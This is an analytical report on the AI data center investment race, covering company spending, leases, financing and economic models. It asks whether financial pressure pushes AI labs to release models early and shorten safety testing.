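# The AI data center spending race and its pressure on companies to move fast

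## The buildout and the argument that it speeds up AI releases

The AI data center race is a competition among technology companies to build the sites where AI models are trained and run. It started among the large cloud providers in 2023 and 2024. By late 2026 a single campus could cost tens of billions of dollars, and the industry was spending hundreds of billions a year. Many observers argue that this spending endangers safety because companies with so much money at stake need revenue soon, and so release models quickly and test them less.

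That argument conflates whether competition drives the spending with whether the spending makes companies rush. Even a clear yes to the first question can leave the second unanswered.

*Compute* means the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A *hyperscaler* is a company that runs very large data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. A *frontier lab*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, develops the most capable models. *Race dynamics* arise when each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because its rivals might get ahead.

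### How the race grew

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the cloud companies' escalation as a game in the firm's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. He first asks how fast you would build if you knew that AI would matter as much as the internet and you owned the only AI company in the world. He argues that you would take your time. You would wait for some revenue, see how the new cooling systems performed, and adjust your designs as chips and models changed, rather than commit to several years of construction at once.

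Cloud companies can't take their time, because they are defending a market that Cahn estimates at $250 billion. When Microsoft or Amazon raises its spending, the other has a reason to follow. Each increase is easy to justify because all of these companies can afford it. Scarcity adds to the pressure, since any land, power and labor that one company does not take will go to another. Smaller firms feel this pressure most because they may never get another chance to buy in.

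Cahn reasons from incentives. He does not trace any particular rise in Amazon's budget to a rise in Microsoft's, and the companies would also have raised their spending together if they all expected strong demand for AI. The imaginary monopolist is the best part of his case because it separates optimism, which can explain why a company builds, from rivalry, which can explain why it builds now. But his argument is about the speed of construction, not about when models go on sale.

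### Stargate, from pledge to concrete

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, entered the race itself in January 2025, when it and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a new company to fund American data centers for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Arm, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia joined as technology partners.

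The announcement included no figure for power. When OpenAI later added 4.5 gigawatts of planned capacity with Oracle, it restated the pledge as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites, which brought the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, according to SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025).

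The capacity actually running is far below such totals. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven Stargate sites in the United States as of April 2026, with over 9 gigawatts planned and 0.6 gigawatts running. All of the running capacity is in Abilene, Texas. Those figures include power for cooling and lighting. For single sites, the group usually gives *IT power*, the capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of the group's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the numbers below are approximate.

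The Abilene data center is probably complete now. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the last two as running from about November 1, which brings the site to 824 megawatts at a cost of $31.2 billion. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The same arrangement applies in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, where construction began in October 2025 and no building was running at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1,750 megawatts there by the end of 2028, at a cost of $66.3 billion.

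OpenAI planned to expand Abilene but dropped the plan in March 2026, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Epoch AI says OpenAI directed the capacity to other locations. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), which summarizes a report in the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, attributes the decision to financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* adds that equipment trouble had taken Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter. On any of these accounts, OpenAI could still walk away from an expansion it had planned, so a plan binds a company much less than a debt does.

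The largest deal came on August 17, 2026, when OpenAI leased a campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. The campus will have about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to OpenAI (2026). The 10 gigawatts reported in headlines refers to the new energy infrastructure behind the site, which includes a $33 billion power plant (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus under a 20-year lease. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028 and the last of the capacity in 2032. OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available, and it expects to fund the payments from revenue and new capital from investors.

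### What the rivals are building

Microsoft's main project is Fairwater, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Its first building opened in April 2026 with 369 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 megawatts and a cost of $85.7 billion by mid-2028, which made it the largest planned site on the group's November list. Microsoft owns the chips. ETCentric's *Microsoft Details $7 Billion Future of Wisconsin AI Data Center*, citing a Wall Street Journal interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reports that they will first train OpenAI's models and that Microsoft itself might become a tenant later.

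Epoch AI's *Goodnight* projects that Google's Goodnight campus, near the town of Claude, Texas, will reach about 1,006 megawatts in late 2027 at a cost of $38.1 billion. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* identifies Crusoe as the developer and operator and Google as the end customer. The campus is part of a $40 billion program of cloud and AI construction in Texas that Google (2025) announced. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as their user, but labels both entries speculative.

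Meta is building Hyperion in Louisiana to train models for its Superintelligence Labs, as Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes. Meta owns the chips and will use them itself. None were running in late November 2026, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 megawatts and $78.2 billion by the end of 2029. In July, Meta raised its stated investment from $10 billion to $50 billion and described a larger, five-gigawatt site, as Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026) reported. Outside investors are funding part of the project. TensorFeed, a data site, lists a $27 billion joint venture owned 80 percent by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20 percent by Meta.

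Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest site now running, at 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's newest ranking. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket maker SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, began it in early 2025. In its filing to go public, SpaceX described training its next model, Grok 5, at the site. It also rents capacity there to other companies, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor among the users. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses* (Sean, 2026) describes plans for more sites in Arizona and Texas, which face public votes on December 9, and notes that SpaceX would have to pay landowners and power companies long before either campus could earn money.

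### Who pays, and who decides on a release

At most of these sites, the company that bears the cost does not decide when a model ships. Oracle buys the chips for Abilene, but OpenAI decides when the next GPT model is ready. Microsoft pays for Fairwater, whose first task is to train models that OpenAI will release. In Memphis, SpaceX both bears the cost and decides when Grok ships, but it is only the landlord for Anthropic's model, Claude. Meta comes closest to combining the two roles, but outside investors hold a large stake in its campus.

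If financial pressure reaches the people who set release dates, it must usually do so through a contract. The clearest case is OpenAI's pledge to buy $300 billion of infrastructure from Oracle. Oracle's spending becomes a bill for OpenAI, and Oracle depends on OpenAI's ability to pay it. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* mentions the pledge together with a $100 billion deal in which Nvidia would pay OpenAI for each gigawatt of Nvidia chips it deployed. The Nvidia deal is an example of *circular financing*, where a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

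For the Ohio lease, Nvidia also promised SB Energy that the finished buildings would keep a minimum value. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, and a new tenant or a sale brings in less than that minimum, Nvidia covers the gap up to $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the structure to a car lease. The guarantee protects the landlord and the lenders. OpenAI must still reimburse Nvidia for every dollar Nvidia pays, according to the securities filing quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*.

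Other contracts are much less binding than their headline value suggests. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the filing quoted in Willison (2026), so Anthropic is only ever committed to about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion. It would lose the chips if it left, however, and may not feel very free to do so if it needs them to serve customers.

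### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the case that the buildout endangers safety is a chain:

1. When rivals spend more on compute, a company has to spend more as well.
2. That spending creates obligations, such as leases, chip orders and interest on debt.
3. The obligations require revenue soon.
4. The need for revenue favors an early release of new models.
5. An early release cuts safety work: the tests for dangerous abilities, the repair of flaws and the safeguards against misuse.

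The argument holds only if every step does, and each step can fail on its own. A company with large advertising profits can meet its obligations without a new model. A company with spare chips can earn money without releasing a model by renting them out, as SpaceX does to a direct competitor. A lab can keep selling last year's model while it tests the next one. And a safety team that works alongside the developers from the start may lose little when the launch is moved to an earlier date.

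### Why money already spent might still matter

Economists' standard objection to this kind of argument is that a rational company ignores *sunk costs*, meaning money already spent that no later decision can recover. Suppose a lab can release a model today or after three more months of testing. Let *g* be the extra profit from releasing today, and *h* the expected cost to the company of the faults that testing would have caught. If the lab has already spent *S* on data centers, releasing today leaves it with *g − h − S*, and waiting leaves it with *−S*. Because *S* is the same in both cases, the lab should release early if *g* is larger than *h*, however much it has spent.

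The usual reply is that much of the money is not sunk. A *committed cost* is a future payment that a company has already promised by contract, such as rent, a chip order or interest. A small, clear example is in the draft terms for the Ohio campus (Pike County, 2026), under which the project's developers would owe $120 million in early payments between signing and 2029, whether or not any building operates.

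This reply needs more care than it usually gets. A payment that falls due on the same day under either choice drops out of the comparison exactly as *S* did. It begins to matter when the company cannot make the payment without the early revenue. Delay then has an additional price, *f*: expensive emergency borrowing, a sale of shares on poor terms, or default. Now the lab releases early if *g + f* is larger than *h*. For a company with plenty of cash, *f* is close to zero. So committed costs should press hard on a lab that lives from one funding round to the next and barely at all on Google. (In both cases *h* covers only the harm that the company itself would pay for, which is a reason to worry about haste even without any debt.)

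AI chips lose value quickly as they age, and this *depreciation* adds to the pressure to move fast. Cahn reports that experts have said nobody will train a frontier model in the same data center twice, because the chips will be out of date by the time the first model is finished. According to DataCenterNews, Nvidia expects the equipment in Ohio to be replaced several times over the 20-year lease, with each replacement bringing it roughly $150 billion to $200 billion in sales. A company that waits a year to earn money from its chips has lost a good part of their useful life. But if it delays a release, it can still use the chips to serve existing models or train new ones, and it then loses only the difference between what the old model earns and what the new one would have earned.

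Investors' expectations create less direct pressure. OpenAI owes no rent in Ohio until 2028, so the lease cannot strain its cash today. But the company has said publicly that investors' capital will help pay for the lease, and investors asked for that much want to see growth well before 2028. A strong new model is the obvious way to show that growth.

Managers may also hurry a product to market to avoid admitting a mistake. Writing off an asset means recording in the accounts that it has lost its value, which lowers reported profit and embarrasses whoever approved the purchase. Rushing for this reason is the error that the economists' objection rules out, but people make it anyway. This pressure may be weaker at the richest companies, which Cahn thought could afford to overbuild because their balance sheets could withstand big write-offs.

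### What evidence would test each step

Evidence that rivals' spending forces a company to spend would include budgets that rise after a competitor's announcement by more than customer demand can explain, or executives privately giving that reason. Researchers can also use formal models of the race to work out what rational companies would do under stated assumptions.

The obligations are easier to check, because listed companies must disclose debts, leases and purchase commitments. The useful details are the due dates and cancellation rights, as the Anthropic contract shows. Whether the obligations require revenue *soon* depends on how the payments due in the next year or two compare with the company's cash, its income from other business and its ability to borrow.

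It is much harder to establish that financial pressure leads to early releases. A launch soon after a large lease does not prove it, since labs now launch models every few months. Better evidence would be internal records showing that a financial deadline moved a launch date, or a comparison of labs that face the same rivals but have different amounts of debt. If labs with heavy near-term payments ship no faster than labs without them, the argument fails at this step. Measures of the effect on safety work include the days allotted to testing before launch, the tests that a lab skipped or shortened, and the safeguards that it introduced late.

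Competition alone may explain why labs rush, which would make the middle steps of the argument unnecessary. A lab may rush a release simply because a competitor is about to launch, even if it has no debt or data centers. Experiments in which people take more risks under competition would support this explanation, but they could not show that spending adds to the pressure unless the experimenters also varied how much the players owed.

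## What company accounts show about spending and obligations

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates this total in *Follow the CAPEX* by adding up the figures that the companies give investors each quarter.

| Company | Spending, third quarter 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
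|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion (the remainder) | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

All four companies raised their spending plans during the year, which could mean that they were following one another or that they all saw the same rise in demand. Amazon's management told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity did not allow it. Cahn's hypothetical monopolist would have spread the spending out, but Amazon gave the size of the market as its reason for not doing so and named no rival. Amazon and Google both expect to spend considerably more in 2027,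 and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars.

### Money promised

Money already spent gives a rational company no reason to hurry, so commitments to future spending matter more. In October 2026 Bloomberg added up the future spending that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had disclosed and got more than $3 trillion, as the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, roughly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, a little less than half of which is rent on data centers whose leases have not started, payable over up to 30 years.

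The total is rough because it includes content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon and some consumer hardware at Meta, and leaves out debt and leases that have already begun. Alphabet's quarterly report gives more precise figures. At the end of September, the company had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not begun, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. It had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

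Nobody should read $3 trillion as a bill due soon, but it is hard to say how much of it the companies could escape. Bloomberg's count does not sort the promises by cancellation rights. The type of contract gives some guidance:

- A guarantee costs Alphabet nothing unless the company it covers fails to pay.
- Rent on an unfinished site can start late if the building is late, as in OpenAI's Ohio lease. Meta's rent on its joint-venture sites in Texas and Louisiana begins in 2028 and 2029.
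- A few contracts have a real exit, such as the 90 days' notice in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

The published totals provide no such guidance for purchases, the largest category. Microsoft's is the only clear case of 2026 spending being delayed. The company cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it chose to slow down.

### Who can pay from their own cash

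*Free cash flow* is the cash a company's operations bring in, less its capital expenditure. The combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Alphabet earned $26.2 billion that quarter, but its capital expenditure was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. A European fine of $5.2 billion explains part of the $9.1 billion shortfall, but free cash flow would have been negative without it. Alphabet raised more than four times the shortfall by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. For a company that can raise money like this, the extra price of delay, called *f* in section 1, is still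 close to zero.

Oracle has less financial flexibility. It was the first large company whose free cash flow turned negative because of AI data centers, and it doesn't expect positive free cash flow again until 2028. In February 2026 it set up a $50 billion program to finance construction planned for its current fiscal year, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026) in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Its finances also depend on those of its suppliers and customers, because it counts on supplier credit and advance payments from customers.

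In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, argued that the planned investment was too large for operating cash flow and that companies would have to turn to debt (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). Private credit to AI-related firms, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, had already grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. The average loan ran for 4.7 years at about 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, nearly the same as for other borrowers. Lenders were treating AI as an ordinary risk even though shareholders were paying for exceptionally high returns, and the economists concluded that one of the two groups might be wrong. They also warned that some financing arrangements hide debt by moving it off the balance sheet, though they judged the risk to the wider economy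 moderate.

The length of those loans matters for release dates because new lenders will look at recent revenue. A company with a 30-year lease has decades to earn the rent, but one with a loan of under five years must repay it or find new lenders while its buildings are still fairly new.

### OpenAI's dependence on investors

The financial pressure is easiest to see at OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, unchanged in two months and about 20 percent below what it had hoped for. OpenAI calculates this figure by combining active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is not what customers paid over twelve months. Landymore puts the third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion, while The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits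 $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80 percent more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. It lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It has also promised to buy $750 billion of computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $150 billion a year, three times its current revenue. The company's own projections, obtained by the Financial Times and summarized in Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026), show it spending about $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and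 2030, a difference that investors and lenders will have to supply.

So OpenAI needs revenue soon, but it is less certain that a new model would supply it. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and 虎嗅网 links the growth to the popularity of GPT-6. But GPT-6 came out in September, so it can explain only the growth at the end of the third quarter. GPT-6.2 followed in November, and according to people inside the company, its poor reception is a main reason revenue stalled.

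Anthropic competes for the same customers from a much stronger financial position. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, and raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Comparing the two labs could now come close to separating the effect of debt from the effect of rivalry.

### When the supplier owns part of the customer

Some of the demand behind these budgets comes from companies that the sellers helped to fund. Google has a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it holds a minority stake. Google includes this contract in its backlog, the $567.7 billion of future revenue that customers have promised it. If Google invests a dollar in such a venture and the venture spends it on Google's services, Google records a dollar of revenue even though no outside money has come in. The deal is circular only to the extent that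 Google's own money pays for it, rather than money from the other owners or the venture's customers.

It is also only 3 percent of the backlog, so it cannot account for much of the demand Google reports. The larger danger is that a supplier with a stake in its customer loses both sales and the value of its investment if the customer fails. Such stakes already have a large effect on Alphabet's profits. In the second quarter the company gained $99 billion on holdings that included Anthropic and SpaceX, and in the third it lost $8.7 billion on them, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026).

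Circular financing could slow an AI lab's release as easily as hurry it. A supplier that owns part of the lab has a reason to give it more time to pay, which would ease the pressure to release, but also has a reason to want a launch that raises the value of the supplier's stake.

### The profits that the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending to infer how much those companies must expect to earn. The five firms they study, the same four plus Oracle, spent a total of $155 billion in 2022. For 2026, the firms' own forecasts, with an analysts' figure for Microsoft, add up to about $755 billion. For 2027, the economists estimate $1.09 trillion. They assume that each firm invests until the last dollar just breaks even, then calculate how much more productive AI equipment must have become to justify the increase.

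The calculation is short. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced what wore out, the firms owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 through 2027 they will spend $2,452 billion. That money has to cover four years of wear and also raise the stock to its new, higher level, which in the model rises in proportion to productivity. The increase in productivity is then

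(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

If AI equipment has become less than 2.7 times as productive, the investment loses money. Investors in the model want a 15 percent return on top of 25 percent yearly depreciation, so each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. A stock of about $1.67 trillion (2.7 times $620 billion) therefore has to earn roughly $670 billion a year, or $250 billion after depreciation. OpenAI and Anthropic currently have combined revenue of less than $120 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair because the same equipment also serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers, but the gap is wide.

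Oracle is the outlier when Wachter and Wachter repeat the exercise for each firm alone. It needs productivity to rise sixfold, while Amazon needs it to double. Oracle is thus making the largest bet for its size, and is funding it with outside money.

The method uses spending to infer what managers believe, so it cannot establish that they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for customers who never came. The model also includes no deadline. The profits have to arrive over the life of the equipment, so delaying a launch from March to June barely changes the total.

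### What a three-month delay costs

This example assumes a one-gigawatt site that costs $80 billion, wears out evenly over five years and has a cost of capital of 8 percent. Five years is between the four that Wachter and Wachter assume for servers and the six that Google uses in its accounts. The price is deliberately high, to favor the argument for moving fast. Epoch AI's estimates for the sites in section 1 come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, and the other estimates that Wachter and Wachter cite range from $10 billion to $40 billion.

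With *C* for the cost, *n* for the life in years and *r* for the cost of capital, the yearly fixed charge is

*F* = *C* × (1/*n* + *r*) = $80 billion × (0.20 + 0.08) = $22.4 billion,

or about $1.9 billion a month. (This charges 8 percent on the full price every year. Equal yearly repayments on a five-year loan would be nearer $20 billion.) The owner bears the charge whether or not anyone releases a new model, so delay costs only the income that the site fails to earn.

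Suppose that prices just cover the fixed charge and the running costs. A full site then earns *F* after running costs, and if a share *u* of it stands idle for *d* years, the owner loses *u* × *F* × *d*. For a delay of three months:

| Share of the site idle | Loss if the site cost $80 billion | Loss if it cost $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| A fifth | $1.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
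| None, because existing models fill it | $0 | $0 |

The middle figure, $1.1 billion, is about nine days of OpenAI's cash use this year. The loss is zero only if the old model earns as much per chip as the new one would have. If it earns a fifth less after running costs, the loss is $1.1 billion, even with every chip in use. Some existing models may not cover their costs. Meta told investors that its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run. It said it expects cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold over the next year, making Muse profitable once revenue has grown.

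### Whether the chips would stand idle

In late 2026 most signs point to a shortage of capacity. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its backlog equals more than four years of cloud sales at that rate. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by over 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft is waiting for capacity it has already arranged to use, and Anthropic rents chips from a direct competitor.

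None of these figures measures idle chips, and a backlog becomes revenue only if the customers pay. OpenAI's flat revenue is the main sign of weaker demand. Its customers have not raised their spending as it planned, so it may find it harder than Google would to use all of a new data center's capacity to run an old model.

A lab that slows its development can also move chips from research to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an imaginary lab that cuts research on new capabilities from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. The numbers are invented and the plan needs enough paying customers, but those customers should exist while capacity is scarce. The cost of a short delay is therefore probably near the bottom of the table for most of the industry, though it could be somewhat higher for OpenAI.

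### How closely capability follows spending

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that progress depends less on compute spending than people who worry about the buildout often assume. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes the efficiency of Anthropic's recent training to rapid progress in algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because the later stage, reinforcement learning, had improved.

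Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that a developer needs about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. This outside estimate is consistent with the direction Kaplan described.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the claim covers only "most" models, and Anthropic's largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as a commenter pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. Second, researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, doubling research compute with the same researchers would speed up progress by about 37 percent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats algorithmic progress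 as partly a product of investment in compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms but still calls compute an important basis of AI research, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Data centers speed up research, but a lab can train a record-setting model without waiting for a new campus to open. Capabilities would also keep rising for some time if construction stopped tomorrow. Where compute does speed up research, it does so equally regardless of how much debt the lab has.

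### Why a model launched when it did

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026. Eleven days earlier, it had raised just over a third of the $30 billion it originally wanted, and its largest rival went public that month. Matt Shumer, an investor who tested the model early, found it almost unusable for really complex tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on launch day that the company still had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to work with.

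A launch would look like this from outside whether managers hurried it to impress investors or the model was finished in mid-November and disappointed people anyway. Complaints about usability are weak evidence of how long the safety tests took. Company accounts list cash, debts and the dates on which payments fall due. Managers choose a launch date, and give their reasons for it, in messages and meetings that companies do not have to include in a quarterly report.

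## What economic models of the race predict

Economists call a competition in which everyone pays and only a few win a *contest*. Lobbying for a government license is a typical example, because the losing companies don't get back what they paid their lobbyists.

A textbook case shows why contestants spend too much. Two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If a firm spends *x* billion and its rival *y* billion, its expected profit in billions is

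100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Each firm raises its budget until another $1 billion adds only $1 billion to its expected winnings. Two identical firms reach that point at $25 billion each. The last billion raises a firm's chance of winning by about one percentage point and lowers its rival's by the same amount, but the firm ignores that loss because its rival bears it. Together, the two firms spend $50 billion competing for a market that their spending doesn't enlarge. The total rises to $67 billion with three firms and $80 billion with five.

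### How much of the investment is excessive

Data centers also serve customers, so only part of the money is wasted this way. Rungcharoenkitkul estimates how much in *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper. In the paper's model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the revenue, and they pay for their data centers partly with debt and circular financing. Using numbers from company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. Where demand is less elastic, meaning customers buy little more when prices fall, the figure rises to about three times. A likely reason is that new capacity in such a market attracts few new customers, so most of its revenue must come from rivals.

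If the roughly $755 billion that the five largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess and about $500 billion would be enough. If it is three times the efficient level, about $250 billion would be enough. Both estimates rest on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. If customers keep switching between several good models, as they do now, companies have less to gain by outspending their rivals.

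Wachter and Wachter interpret the same spending as a sign that companies expect AI to be enormously productive. Their estimates imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra economic growth by 2030. Their method assumes that each firm's last dollar of spending breaks even. This is also true in a contest, but some of the return is then revenue taken from rivals, which adds nothing to the economy. So if the BIS model is right, their method overstates how productive AI has to be to justify the spending.

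The BIS model also predicts that rushing to commit money early makes a bust more likely. Companies that build early to get a head start must choose the size of their data centers before they know how much customers will pay. If revenue then disappoints, companies with debts may have to sell equipment. AI hardware has few other uses, so the natural buyers are other AI companies, which are probably short of money at the same time. Equipment prices fall, and the losses grow with the amount borrowed. Circular financing can spread one firm's failure to others, especially when a few firms dominate the network. The BIS's annual report compared the AI boom to earlier investment in canals, railroads and the internet, which eventually reversed and caused recessions, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026).

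None of this involves release dates or safety tests, so a company can build far too many data centers and still test its models thoroughly.

### More firms, more resources and more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

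If a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. The intuition is that a firm's caution does the most good if that firm builds AGI first, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a competitor. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

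Giving every firm more resources is closer to what the data center buildout does. In the model, this always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has room to spend on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous.

This contradicts the simple claim that more compute means more danger. It also means a cap on compute could backfire in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. It is hard to know whether today's industry is above or below the critical number of firms. Some AI executives warn of catastrophe while they race, which is how firms above that number would behave. But an executive who thinks AGI will probably turn out very well could give the same warning.

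The effect of adding firms also depends on how economists model the race. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make the players less reckless. In this model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on a developer's AI model and bear some of the cost when it fails. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. A lab that badly needs revenue therefore has some reason to be careful, at least about failures that its customers would notice and lose money on.

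### How much faster a race goes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much competition speeds up the most dangerous stretch of AI development. This *takeoff period* begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their compute to put into making their AI more capable. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. Going slower gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer.

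A lab that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways. It gets its profits sooner, worth 0.25 percent of their value a month, and it improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, which Gan's numbers make worth another 2.5 percent. But the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, because its two rivals bear the rest. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by three times its own gain:

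3 × (0.25 + 2.5) ≈ 8.3 percent a month.

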